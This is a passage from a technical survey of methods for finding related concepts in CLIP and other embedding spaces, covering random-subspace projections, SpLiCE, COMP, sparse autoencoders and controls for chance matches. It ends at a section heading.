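Trying every subset of the vocabulary would take far too long, so the algorithm first selects candidates. Its inputs are the target, the vocabulary, the number of random draws, the number of words per draw and the number of candidates, $K$. With the values that Jiang and colleagues used for the draws, it works as follows:

1. Draw 50 words at random and project their span out of the target and all other words.
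2. Compute the cosine of the target's residual with every other residual.
3. Do this for 10 draws and add up each word's cosines.
4. Keep the $K$ words with the highest totals.
5. Compute $S_M$ for subsets of these candidates and return the subset with the lowest value.

The procedure stops only after a fixed number of draws and subsets. With $K=10$, it has 1,023 non-empty subsets to check. "Lowest" presumably means closest to zero, since the score can be negative. The definition requires a minimal set, but the last step does not look for the smallest one.

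The first four steps are the residual version of the concept draws described under "Comparing concepts inside random subspaces", which makes the paper the closest thing to a published test of that method on CLIP. The vocabulary comes from the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts from 1961. Jiang and colleagues do not say which CLIP model they used or whether they put the words into a template. To keep out synonyms, they excluded words with a cosine of 0.9 or more to the target and words nearly identical to it according to WordNet.

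### Candidates and cosine neighbours

For "eggplant", the ten words with the highest plain cosines include "vegetable" but not "purple". After the random projections, both are in the top ten. The other published examples change even more:

| Target | Only in the cosine top ten | Only in the top ten after projection |
|---|---|---|
| eggplant | potato, tomato, espagnol, eternal, e.g. | purple, purple-black, plum, lilac, turnips |
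| king | thet, thatt, beast, killed, queen's | royalty, princess, princes, ruling, handsomest |
| advise | spoken, askin, concur, applies, said | guidelines, guidance, tips, advisory, reminder |
| work-out | healthy, worked, on-the-job, busy-work, out'n | gym, running, jogs, dumbbells, conditioning |
| poem | "!", ya, eh, yes, ";" | poems, rhyming, sonnet, lyrics, recited |

The last step picks a subset of these candidate words. The paper does not list the final boundaries for these targets, so the table shows only the effect of the random projections. The lists are clearly better after projection, but they still contain rephrasings. The list for "poem" includes "poems", "poetizing" and "poetically", as well as both "sonnet" and "sonnets".

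For a larger test, Jiang and colleagues used Wu-Palmer similarity, a score of up to 1 that depends on how specific two words' closest shared category in WordNet is. They averaged it over each target's top ten words:

| Targets | Plain cosine | After random projections |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random words | 0.223 ± 0.006 | 0.245 ± 0.007 |
| 300 common nouns | 0.343 ± 0.008 | 0.422 ± 0.008 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The gain for common nouns is far too large to be due to chance, while the gain for random words is small. Wu-Palmer similarity measures only the category relation, so "purple" scores low as a neighbour of "eggplant", as does "gym" for "work-out". The test may therefore miss some of the improvement visible in the examples.

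The test does not show that the random subspaces are responsible. Given Levi and Gilboa's ratio for captions, projecting out 50 random words removes about 98 per cent of the squared length of the mean that all text embeddings share. A large shared mean would be expected to put words like "eh" and exclamation marks at the top of the list for "poem", and subtracting the mean might remove them just as well. Jiang and colleagues compare their lists only with the plain cosine ranking, not with a centred or whitened one.

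The improvement may also come from giving finer distinctions more weight. *LiteEmbed* (2026) examined the directions along which CLIP's text embeddings vary most. The first mostly separates broad categories, such as cats from cars, while the fourth separates cat breeds from each other. Removing random words weakens the directions of greatest variation most, so it weakens broad distinctions more than fine ones.

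### Tests with categories and descriptions

Jiang and colleagues also tested partial orthogonality by removing one word at a time. They chose nine categories, such as "vehicle", "beverage" and "furniture", with ten words in each. They projected out each category name and measured how much the cosines between words fell, relative to the falls for 10,000 sampled embeddings. Cosines within the matching category fell more than those within other categories. Removing "food" also considerably lowered the cosines between beverages, probably because one sense of "food" in WordNet includes drinks.

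This result follows partly from the removal formula, which makes pairs close to the removed word lose the most similarity. The test confirms that "coffee" and "tea" are close to "beverage", but the plain cosine would show this too.

One test of the boundaries used one-sentence descriptions of 50 nouns, written by ChatGPT. On average, the embeddings of these descriptions were closer in angle to the spans of the nouns' boundaries than to the spans of random words. In a separate example, the boundary of "car" was closer to the span of "road" and "vehicle" than to that of "sea" and "boat".

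Random words are an easy baseline to beat. The description of an eggplant mentions a "purple or dark-colored vegetable", and almost any words related to eggplants would be closer to it than random ones. Jiang and colleagues do not report a comparison with the span of the top cosine neighbours, which would show whether the search for a boundary adds anything.

### What a score of zero can hide

They also report how close the algorithm came to a score of zero for 1,000 random words. The last column below gives a rough estimate of the score after removing $K$ words unrelated to the target. Under the simplifying assumptions of the section on random subspaces, this removal lowers the average cosine from $c_0$ to $c_0/(1+Kc_0)$. Here $c_0$ is 0.51, from Levi and Gilboa's measurements of captions.

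| Candidates ($K$) | Reported score | Expected for $K$ unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.345 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.008 | 0.08 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the low scores that boundaries in CLIP are small. But a single unrelated word would lower the score about as much as their best candidate did. With more candidates, the algorithm does better than unrelated words would, partly because it picks the best of up to 1,023 subsets. Without a control that picks the best subset of random words, it is unclear how much of the remaining difference comes from meaning.

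The score behaves this way because, like Levi and Gilboa's conformity, it depends on only one direction, in this case the average of the other rescaled residuals. For text embeddings, this average mostly reflects what is left of the shared mean. Subtracting the mean first brings the score close to zero before any word is removed, so the empty set is already nearly a boundary.

A simple model shows that the average cosine can fall to zero while some words are still related to the target. Suppose ten words are related to the target. After mean-centring, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the target and 0.25 with each of the others. The vectors also contain a shared mean of the size that Levi and Gilboa found, and the search uses them without centring. Removing one of the ten words lowers the target's average cosine with unrelated words from 0.51 to 0.22. Removing two lowers it to 0.08, and removing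 three lowers it to exactly 0. The three words are then a boundary by the relaxed definition, at least if the vocabulary is large enough that the other seven related words hardly affect the average. But each of those seven still has a cosine of 0.36 with the target after the removal.

The choice of the three words is also arbitrary, because all 120 ways to choose three words out of ten score the same in this model. Two sets with no word in common give different projections of the target, and the cosine between them is only 0.5 once the shared mean is left out. The proof that all boundaries contain the same information therefore does not carry over to the relaxed version. With real embeddings the scores would differ slightly, and these tiny differences could determine which set the algorithm returns.

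The length of the residual would help readers interpret a score, but Jiang and colleagues do not report it. In the model, the three words account for 76 per cent of the target's squared length before centring, but only 50 per cent after. So a score can be zero even when the words leave half of what distinguishes the target unexplained. If the residual is very short, its cosines mostly reflect noise.

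Low cosines are also common by chance. Two random directions in 512 dimensions usually have a cosine between -0.09 and 0.09. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong about orthogonality between emotion vectors, Kiho Park agreed that the original experiments had lacked baselines for this effect and pointed to a revised paper that included them.

Another limit is that the algorithm returns a set of words even if the vocabulary lacks the best explanation, as a vocabulary drawn from 1961 texts lacks "smartphone". Because a span also contains differences between its vectors, "plum" minus "peach" might stand in for a missing "purple", and the list would then show the two fruits but not the colour.

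### Independence-preserving embeddings

Jiang and colleagues also ask whether vectors could represent conditional independence correctly in principle. They define an independence-preserving embedding as an assignment of vectors to random variables in which partial orthogonality between vectors always implies conditional independence between the variables.

To build one, they draw a graph that links directly related variables. They then write down a matrix with 1 on the diagonal, a number $\varepsilon$ for each link and 0 everywhere else. The inverse of this matrix gives the dot products of the vectors. For clouds, rain and umbrellas, with links from clouds to rain and from rain to umbrellas, $\varepsilon=-0.5$ gives

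$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&0\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\0&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1.5&1&0.5\\1&2&1\\0.5&1&1.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Clouds and umbrellas have a dot product of 0.5. Removing rain subtracts 1 × 1/2, which leaves 0, as it should.

This construction needs as many dimensions as there are variables. Jiang and colleagues prove that a random projection to fewer dimensions approximately preserves the boundaries. But for 5,000 variables with boundaries of two members and a permitted error of 0.1, their formula requires at least 2 trillion dimensions, so the guarantee doesn't cover a space with 512. They leave open whether CLIP's text embeddings preserve the independences in its training data.

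Independence and geometry are exactly linked in models like CLIP, but in a different way. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embeddings and Interaction Decompositions* (Trager, Achille and colleagues, 2024) studies the probability that a model assigns to each caption for a given image. Suppose captions combine a colour and an object, and the two are independent for every image. If the image vectors span the whole space, then each caption's vector must be the sum of a mean, a part for the colour and a part for the object. These parts need not be at right angles.

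Trager and colleagues also point out that adding the same vector to every caption leaves these probabilities unchanged. Such a shift does change which captions are partially orthogonal, so partial orthogonality cannot follow from these probabilities alone. (CLIP has less freedom to shift its captions, because it scales vectors to length 1 and also trains on the choice of an image for a caption.)

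According to *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026), CLIP's embeddings are not guaranteed to be sums of contributions from individual words. The vector for "purple" may therefore differ from whatever represents the colour in the embedding of "eggplant", so projecting "purple" out of "eggplant" may remove too little or too much.

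### Later work

No one appears to have published an independent replication of these experiments on CLIP or a newer encoder. Jiang's doctoral dissertation, *Geometric and Algebraic Structures in Foundation Model Representations* (2025), includes the study with the same numbers and no new tests.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses the similar-sounding term "conditional orthogonality" for a different property, that broad concepts and their subtypes lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. Nguyen and colleagues object that orthogonality conditions for hierarchies do not capture how close a concept is to its own subtypes, which is the property they tested in CLIP.

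*How Causality Bridges the Semantic Gap* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor, and uses partial orthogonality in the opposite direction. It starts with measurements whose meaning is partly unknown, such as unlabelled signals from a car. The method estimates which signals depend on each other, then searches for a text vector to match each unlabelled signal. Where two signals are independent given their causes, the residuals of their vectors should have a similarity of zero. A language model then turns each vector into a name.

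In one case, the estimated graph placed an unlabelled signal between vertical acceleration and pitch rate, and the system correctly named it "longitudinal acceleration". On the car data with half of the names hidden, the system was 2.2 times as accurate as the strongest alternative. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the text encoder and trained other parts of the system for this task, so the result does not show that an unmodified encoder represents independence in this way.

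## Subspaces and concept lists learned from data

A random subspace has no connection with meaning, and orthogonalisation works only if the user knows which concept to remove. Several other methods compute directions from data, such as lists of nouns and adjectives, the images around a query, or a large set of embeddings. Some rank candidates by one aspect of the query, some group an image's neighbours, and some return a few concepts whose vectors sum to roughly the query's vector.

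### Subspaces for nouns and adjectives

Nouns mostly name things, while adjectives often describe how things look. In *Parts of Speech–Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues use this difference to separate content from appearance. To capture content, they look for a subspace in which nouns have long projections and adjectives, verbs and adverbs have short ones.

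Let the columns of $X_N$ be the embeddings of nouns, and let each $X_j$ hold those of another part of speech. The goal is a matrix $W$ with $k$ orthonormal columns that maximises

$$(1-\alpha)\lVert W^\top X_N\rVert^2-\alpha\sum_{j\neq N}\lVert W^\top X_j\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much the other parts of speech count. This expression equals the sum of the diagonal entries of $W^\top CW$, with

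$$C=(1-\alpha)X_NX_N^\top-\alpha\sum_{j\neq N}X_jX_j^\top.$$

The $k$ eigenvectors of $C$ with the largest eigenvalues maximise the objective, so a single eigendecomposition finds the subspace. Swapping the roles of nouns and adjectives gives a subspace for appearance.

The subtraction distinguishes this method from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Suppose that nouns have an average squared component of 5 along one direction and 3 along another, and that adjectives, the only other class in this example, have 4 and 1. With PCA on the nouns, the first direction would be selected. With $\alpha=1/2$, the first direction has an objective value of (5 - 4)/2 = 0.5 and the second has (3 - 1)/2 = 1, so the second is selected because it is more specific to nouns.

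Oldfield and colleagues took 112,219 nouns, 18,021 adjectives, 7,295 verbs and 3,910 adverbs from WordNet, leaving out words that belong to more than one class. They did the calculation in the tangent space to the unit sphere at the average embedding, then mapped the results back to the sphere. Mapping a vector into the tangent space removes its component along the average, so the method includes a form of mean-centring.

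They tested the subspaces on an image generator that uses CLIP's text embeddings. Given an artist's name, the generator produced a mixture of portraits of the artist and pictures in the artist's style. Projecting out the noun subspace left only the style, and projecting out the adjective subspace left only the person. They also built a subspace from the names of 830 artists. Removing it stopped the generator from imitating Qi Baishi, a painter whose name was not on the list, so the subspace seems to cover artistic style more generally.

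A test on image classification is harder to interpret. Oldfield and colleagues projected image embeddings from CLIP ViT-B/32 onto a 500-dimensional noun subspace and chose the class name with the highest cosine similarity. Accuracy rose on 14 of 15 datasets, but by less than 2 percentage points on 12 of them. The two larger gains were on photographs of shoes (from 82.2 to 87.7 per cent) and facial expressions (from 37.8 to 44.7 per cent). Expressions such as anger are not objects, so a better separation of objects from appearance does not obviously explain the largest gain. The full space has 512 dimensions, so the projection removes only 12. The test therefore supports removing a few directions that matter little for nouns, but it does not show that a small noun subspace would rank concepts well.

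For a word search, the noun subspace should favour things of the same kind, and the adjective subspace should favour things that look alike, such as a basketball and an orange. Oldfield and colleagues did not test word lists made this way. The method cannot separate the two meanings of "crane", because both are nouns.

### Groups among an image's neighbours

The neighbours of a photograph can each share something with it while having little in common with each other. A picture of an astronaut may have neighbours that show other astronauts, hikers or sunsets. Nizan, Shrout and Tal (2025), in *Concept Retrieval*, use this to split the neighbours into themes without any text:

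1. Collect all images whose cosine with the query exceeds a fairly low threshold.
2. For each of these neighbours, compute its cosines with the others and fit two bell curves (Gaussians) to them. Two separate peaks suggest that some of the images share a concept with this neighbour and the rest do not.
3. Drop neighbours for which either group is too small or the query falls into the lower group. From the rest, pick the neighbour with the largest gap $(\mu_1-\sigma_1)-(\mu_2+\sigma_2)$, where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the means of the upper and lower curves and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ their standard deviations. Its upper group is the concept set.
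4. Run PCA on the concept set, keep just enough directions to account for 25 per cent of the variance, and project the query onto them. The images closest to this projection form the first list.
5. Find the tenth of the embeddings that best match the concept set's average, subtract their projections onto the same directions, and search for the next concept.

The last step applies orthogonalisation to some of the candidates instead of the query. Since most embeddings stay unchanged, a concept can still appear in later lists as part of another theme. Nizan and colleagues describe the five lists for the astronaut as an astronaut with a planet in the background, a person with a backpack on a journey, sunsets, heroic figures in otherworldly settings, and cartoon astronauts.

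It is less clear why the projection in step 4 should isolate a theme. PCA describes how the members of a set differ. In a set of pictures of dogs jumping for a frisbee, the main directions corresponded to the height of the jump, the breed and the distance from the camera. The features the pictures share are mostly in their average, which PCA normally subtracts first.

Nizan and colleagues compared three lists per image with two simpler methods, k-means (a standard clustering algorithm) and dividing the 60 nearest images into three sets.

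| Score | Concept Retrieval | k-means | Nearest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the query | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Consistency within a list | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Variety within a list | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Difference between lists | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The last row shows a real difference. Its score is (1 − cosine)/2, so the average cosine between a list's concept vector and the most similar other concept is 0.70 for Concept Retrieval, 0.90 for k-means and 0.98 for the nearest images. The variety score is less convincing, because it measures how much of the variation lies in a few directions, not how much variation there is. Concept Retrieval's lists vary less in total than the nearest images do. The consistency score is the length of a list's average vector, so for embeddings of length 1 the total variance is about 1 − 0.87² = 0.24 for Concept Retrieval and 0.31 for the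 nearest images.

In a study with 32 people and 21 lists, 95 per cent of participants saw a common concept in the images of a list. When they saw the query image, 79 per cent found the concept in it at least partly, compared with 33 per cent for a random image. The result for random images suggests that many of the concepts were broad. Participants considered all three lists for an image different in 67 per cent of cases.

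The method needs no training and took 4.29 seconds per image for three concepts. It works poorly for concepts that are rare in the collection, because they do not form a second peak. The user also cannot choose the themes. Nizan and colleagues expect it to work for sentences and documents too. A list of single words would be harder, since a theme needs many members to show up as a group.

### SpLiCE: a query as a short sum of words

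*Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) represents an image embedding as a weighted sum of a few word vectors. The words in the sum are the neighbours, and their weights show how much each contributes.

The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common words and the 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of images. Bhalla and colleagues removed entries until no two had a cosine above 0.9, which takes out many rephrasings before the search starts. They mean-centre images and words separately and rescale them to length 1. If $u$ is the centred image embedding and the columns of $D$ are the centred word vectors, the ideal would be the smallest number of words whose weighted sum has a cosine of at least $1-\varepsilon$ with $u$. Finding it exactly would take too long, so they solve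 an easier problem:

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \lVert Dw-u\rVert^2+2\lambda\sum_i w_i.$$

The first term measures the error of the sum. The second penalises every weight and sets most of them to exactly zero. With $\lambda$ around 0.2 to 0.3, between 5 and 20 words keep a nonzero weight. Bhalla and colleagues allow no negative weights because it is unclear what a negative amount of "tiger" would mean.

SpLiCE drops near-synonyms for the same reason that orthogonalisation does. At the solution, every word with a positive weight has a dot product of exactly $\lambda$ with the residual $u-Dw$, and no other word has a higher one. Suppose the query is "dog", with (invented) centred cosines of 0.80 with "family dog", 0.76 with "pet dog" and 0.50 with "leash". The two phrases have a cosine of 0.95 with each other and 0.20 with "leash". For $\lambda=0.2$, the solution gives "family dog" a weight of 0.56,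 "leash" 0.19 and "pet dog" 0. Once "family dog" is in the sum, the dot product of "pet dog" with the residual is only 0.19, just below the limit. A plain ranking would have placed "pet dog" second. (For a query that is itself a word, one has to remove it from the vocabulary first, or the best sum is the word alone.)

The published examples look sensible. The leading concepts averaged over ImageNet's photographs of curly-coated retrievers, a breed with black curls, were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Those for digital clocks included "lcd display" and "countdown". Those for monarch butterflies included "lilac flowers", and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the validation photographs of the species. "Lilac flowers" is therefore related to the photographs, but not necessarily to the phrase "monarch butterfly".

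The approach assumes that CLIP adds concepts together. To test this, Bhalla and colleagues put two pictures on one blank image and approximated its embedding by a weighted sum of the two pictures' separate embeddings. The weights were close to one half, and the sum had a cosine of about 0.76 with the combined image's actual embedding. For two joined captions, the cosine was 0.88. Part of this agreement comes from the embeddings' shared mean. If three unrelated images had pairwise cosines of 0.47, the sum of two of their embeddings would have a cosine of about 0.55 with the third. The results support addition as an approximation, at least for things placed side by side.

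Replacing embeddings with their SpLiCE versions lowers accuracy somewhat. In a test on portraits of celebrities, accuracy fell from 98 to 97 per cent for gender and from 91 to 88 per cent for whether the person wears glasses. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero lowered accuracy for glasses further, to 69 per cent, but hardly affected gender (96 per cent). Using SpLiCE versions reduced accuracy more on ImageNet, where many classes are animals that two words cannot describe, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary recovered much of the lost accuracy.

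Bhalla and colleagues compared their vocabulary with 15,000 random directions and found that the cosine similarity between the original embedding and its reconstruction was often about the same for both. They attribute this to parts of the embedding that have nothing to do with meaning. However, the word-based reconstructions were far more accurate than the random ones when used for classification. A close fit is therefore no evidence that SpLiCE has chosen the right words, so the words need a separate check.

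### COMP: word sets with a common theme

Sparse sums can also be hard to read, because each new word only has to explain what the earlier ones left over. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, address this with an algorithm called COMP (Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit), which builds the sum one word at a time. The first word is the one closest to the target. From then on, if $S$ is the set of words chosen so far and $r$ is the residual, COMP adds the word $b$ with the highest

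$$r\cdot b+\frac{\beta}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}b\cdot s,$$

and then recalculates all weights. The first term rewards words that explain the residual, and the second rewards similarity to the words already in the set.

For example, suppose the set contains several words for red and $\beta=0.3$. "Scarlet" has a dot product of 0.10 with the residual and an average cosine of 0.80 with the set, so it scores 0.10 + 0.24 = 0.34. "Telephone" has a larger dot product with the residual (0.30) but an average cosine of only 0.05 with the set, so it scores 0.30 + 0.015 = 0.315, and COMP selects "scarlet" instead. COMP thus includes some of the near-synonyms that SpLiCE and orthogonalisation remove.

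Gentile and colleagues use COMP to describe parts of CLIP's image encoder in a framework they call SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads). The encoder contains attention heads, units that pass information between areas of an image. Each head has a weight matrix that determines what information it passes on. Singular value decomposition splits this matrix into 64 pairs of an input and an output direction, ordered by strength. SITH maps the output directions into the space that images and texts share, where COMP describes each with a few words. This requires a vocabulary but no images. The following sets come from a version of CLIP ViT-L/14:

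- pink red, red telephone, red and white factors, scarlet reds, red background
- late december, winterwear, barren trees in winter, winter buds, winter in valley
- ocean beach, surf culture, sandiego, catalina island, southern california
- two girls, doublepack, two combatants, comedy duos, two credit cards

The third set mixes a sport with the places where people practise it, so it contains things that typically occur together as well as members of a category. The last set is the most interesting for a search because its members have only the number two in common.

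Gentile and colleagues compared COMP with plain cosine ranking and with a version of COMP that lacks the second term. Cosine ranking gave coherent sets that covered only a small part of the vector, even with 50 words. Leaving out the second term gave better reconstructions but less coherent sets, and COMP was in between. A language model rated the coherence. Since COMP selects words for their similarity to each other, high ratings are expected and do not show that the direction itself has a single theme.

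Gentile and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing the model. Using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of birds in front of the wrong habitat, they switched off every direction whose word set was about backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 73.5 to 82.7 per cent overall, and from 47.9 to 70.6 per cent on the hardest group of pictures. Switching off the same number of random directions lowered the two figures to 72.0 and 45.1 per cent. The words therefore predicted what the directions do in the model. The experiment did not include the simpler ways of choosing words, so it does not show that the coherence term was necessary.

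### Sparse autoencoders

SpLiCE and COMP can use only concepts that are in their vocabulary. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* draws the same contrast in 2025 between SpLiCE's fixed dictionary and methods that learn one. Sparse autoencoders, which Dhimoïla and colleagues used to study the modality gap, belong to the second kind. For an embedding $u$, a sparse autoencoder computes

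$$w=T(Eu+b),\qquad \hat u=Dw,$$

where $T$ keeps the largest positive entries and sets the others to zero. The columns of $D$ are the atoms, and $w$ contains their weights. Training adjusts $E$, $b$ and $D$ until $\hat u$ is close to $u$ for most embeddings in a large collection. Afterwards, one multiplication by $E$ gives the weights, so there is no optimisation problem to solve for each query.

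The atoms come without names, so Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, name each one after the vocabulary word whose CLIP vector is closest to it, then check whether the name is valid. One atom has a cosine similarity of 0.59 with "smile", and the images and captions that activate it most show or mention smiles. But only 140 of the 6,144 atoms in that autoencoder passed the check. For the rest, a user has to guess what each atom represents from the examples that activate it.

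The simplest way to get neighbours from an autoencoder is to list the atoms with the largest weights for the query. Another is to compare the weights of two items instead of their embeddings. When Zaigrajew and colleagues did this for a photograph of an Irish police car, the closest image was the same as in the ordinary search, but the second-closest showed the same type of vehicle from another angle. A third option is to change a weight and search again. Raising a weight is the reverse of orthogonalisation. When they raised the weight of the "germany" atom from 0.3 to 20 and more, a German police car moved into second place.

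Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, measure how atoms relate to each other. They trained autoencoders with 4,096 atoms on 600,000 embeddings of images and captions from COCO, for CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and another model, AIMv2. Their bridge score for atoms $i$ and $j$ is

$$B_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[w_i^{\text{image}}\,w_j^{\text{text}}\big]\;(d_i\cdot d_j),$$

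where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the atoms' vectors and the average runs over images with their captions. A pair scores highly only if the two atoms are often active together and also point in similar directions. A visual atom for surfboards, for example, had high scores with a whole group of text atoms for related descriptions. The product favours typical companions whose vectors are also similar, and it gives a low score to companions at right angles to each other, however often they occur together.

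The score is necessary because nearly all the weight went to atoms that were active only for images or only for text. Yet many of these atoms pointed in directions that barely separate images from text. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off in $T$, which only one medium passes if its values along an atom are slightly higher than the other's. Dhimoïla and colleagues found mostly shared atoms after adding a reward for similar weights, so whether a concept looks shared depends partly on the autoencoder's training.

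### Stability across training runs

An autoencoder starts from random numbers, so a second training run on the same data can produce different atoms. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings. For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms one to one to maximise the average similarity. The average was 0.16 over all 4,096 atoms, but 0.92 when they compared only the 512 atoms with the highest average weight in each run.

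Those 512 atoms account for about 99 per cent of the total weight. If they match at 0.92, the remaining 3,584 can average at most about 0.05, which is no better than chance. The stable atoms stand for common things such as "red" or "two women". Some unstable atoms also make sense, such as "yaks" and "valentines day hearts", but they contribute so little to the reconstruction that another run may not find them. The atoms are therefore much more reliable for finding the neighbours of "red" than those of "yak", and unusual concepts are often the reason to look beyond the cosine ranking. The most used atoms also stayed much the same when the training data changed from five images per caption to five captions per image.

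Newer training methods reduce the problem. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) suspect that the encoder causes it, because a single multiplication gives poor weights and training then fits the atoms to those weights. Their method, ConSDL, solves for each input's weights separately, using nearly the same optimisation problem as SpLiCE, and then adjusts the dictionary. It also penalises atoms that are active together and nearly identical.

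Across two vision models and two language models, the atoms of different ConSDL runs had an average similarity of 0.84. This is 17.6 per cent above the average of six kinds of autoencoder, but only 1.9 per cent above the best of them. The autoencoder average must be about 0.71, far above the 0.16 for SigLIP 2. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, since Choi and colleagues used an earlier layer of CLIP and included vectors for parts of images, but the gap shows that autoencoders do not always score as low as 0.16.

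On CLIP ViT-B/16, with 12,288 atoms, about 9,000 ConSDL atoms had a similarity above 0.7 across runs, compared with 4,000 for a standard autoencoder. Some of the additional atoms make finer distinctions. The standard autoencoder had one atom for beer bottles and related objects, while ConSDL had five, including atoms for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. A "Golden Retriever" atom from a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six in a larger one, including atoms for fur, tails and puppies. Such atoms mostly give someone looking for related concepts parts and features of the query. ConSDL also takes longer to train, and Choi and colleagues tested it only on fairly small models.

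High stability can also be misleading. Without the penalty for similar atoms, ConSDL's stability score on CLIP rose from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the atoms were duplicates. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) criticises the earlier "archetypal" autoencoders, whose atoms have to lie among the data points. The comparison that seemed to show their stability started every run from the same dictionary, so the runs were similar from the outset.

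*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that, in language models, atoms can have plausible explanations even if they do not reappear in another run. The share of stable atoms fell sharply for a model with random weights. Retraining is therefore a useful check before drawing conclusions from a list of atoms.

### The methods side by side

The studies used different models, queries and scores, so the following table compares what the methods require and return, not how well they work.

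| Method | Data needed | Training | Output | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random subspaces | Embeddings of the vocabulary | None | The cosine ranking with random errors | Chance moves words up; averaging restores the cosine order |
| Orthogonalisation | A concept to remove | None | Neighbours of what is left of the query | Noise grows with each removal; other biases can increase |
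| Parts-of-speech subspaces | Word lists for each part of speech | One eigenvector calculation | A ranking by content or by appearance | Cannot separate two senses of a noun; the user must choose $k$ |
| Concept Retrieval | A large image collection | None | Several lists of images, one per theme | Misses rare concepts; the user cannot choose the themes |
| SpLiCE | A vocabulary and average embeddings | None | A short list of words with weights | Misses concepts that need longer phrases; often fits no better than random vectors |
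| COMP | A vocabulary | None | A set of words around one theme | Can look coherent while leaving much of the vector unexplained |
| Sparse autoencoder | Hundreds of thousands of embeddings or more | Yes | Unnamed atoms with weights | Atoms for rare concepts change from run to run |

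## Telling related concepts from chance matches

Every method described so far returns a list for any query, even if nothing in the vocabulary is related to it. Some of these lists look meaningful by luck, and a researcher who tries many subspaces, removals or settings will find more of them. People are also good at finding a theme in a list once they have seen it, so a convincing list is weak evidence until a control test measures how often such lists appear by chance.

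### How often a random list has a theme

Suppose a vocabulary of 5,000 words includes 50 words for kitchen items, and a broken method returns ten random words as the neighbours of "coffee". About one list in 9,300 will contain at least three kitchen words, such as "ladle", "oven" and "whisk". Such a list might well impress someone, but so might three words from another group, since few people decide in advance to look for kitchen items. If the vocabulary consists of 100 groups of this size, about one list in 93 will contain at least three words from the same group. A search through 500 random subspaces would then produce five or six such lists. The real number of possible themes is larger, because words belong to several groups at once (a lemon is a fruit, a colour and a flavour).

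Related words have similar embedding vectors, so they tend to enter a list together. If a random error lifts "violin" into the top ten, it probably lifts "cello" too, because the two words are related to each other, even if neither is related to the query.

Random vectors in GPT-2-large, an older language model from OpenAI, give an idea of how common chance matches are. The model has about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with a vector of 1,280 entries. The ten tokens closest to a random vector are usually a jumble. Two tokens from one such list, "female" and "alt", had a cosine similarity of only 0.06. In perhaps a fifth of cases, however, many of the ten share a feature, such as being third-person singular verbs. That fraction is an informal estimate made without blind raters. If it is roughly right, someone who looks at 20 random vectors will see about four themes that arise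 by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it pictures of people, and found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper notes that several methods for explaining neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

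### A circle of ten unrelated words

A deliberate search can find much more striking patterns. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) shows that the vectors of the twelve months form a circle when projected onto their two main directions of variation. Their table of dot products is nearly circulant, meaning that the dot product of two months depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the calendar. The pattern appears both in large language models and in word2vec, a much simpler method for learning word vectors from text.

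Simon (2026), in *How to win a beer with high-dimensional statistics*, describes a bet with Dhruva Karkada, who worked on that paper. Simon had to find ten random-seeming words whose word2vec vectors formed an equally clear circle. A vocabulary of 25,000 words allows about 3 × 10³⁷ sets of ten. From plots of random sets, Simon guessed that one in 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, would make a decent circle. If so, there are more than 10³² suitable sets, and the only difficulty is finding one. The search went through three versions:

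1. Draw tens of thousands of random sets and keep the one with the highest score for looking circular. The best set was borderline.
2. Starting from a set, repeatedly drop the worst word and put in the best replacement from the whole vocabulary. This worked well.
3. Do the same, but score each set by how closely its dot products match a chosen circulant table. This worked best.

The result was a clear circle of ten seemingly unrelated words and a matching circulant table. Producing this took an afternoon with an AI coding agent.

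Simon notes that the dot products in the false circle varied less than half as much as those of the months, so the strength of the pattern still set the months apart. Simon also doubts that the trick would work with 50 words, and a count of the available choices supports this. Picking ten words provides about 124 bits of freedom to fit 45 dot products, or 2.8 bits each. Picking 50 provides about 516 bits to fit 1,225 dot products, or 0.4 bits each.

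Searches for related concepts often use a milder version of this procedure. Jiang and colleagues' algorithm returns the best of up to 1,023 subsets, and a researcher who browses random subspaces for an interesting list does the same by hand. In both cases, the right comparison is with the best result of an equally long search through meaningless data.

### Patterns that random categories share

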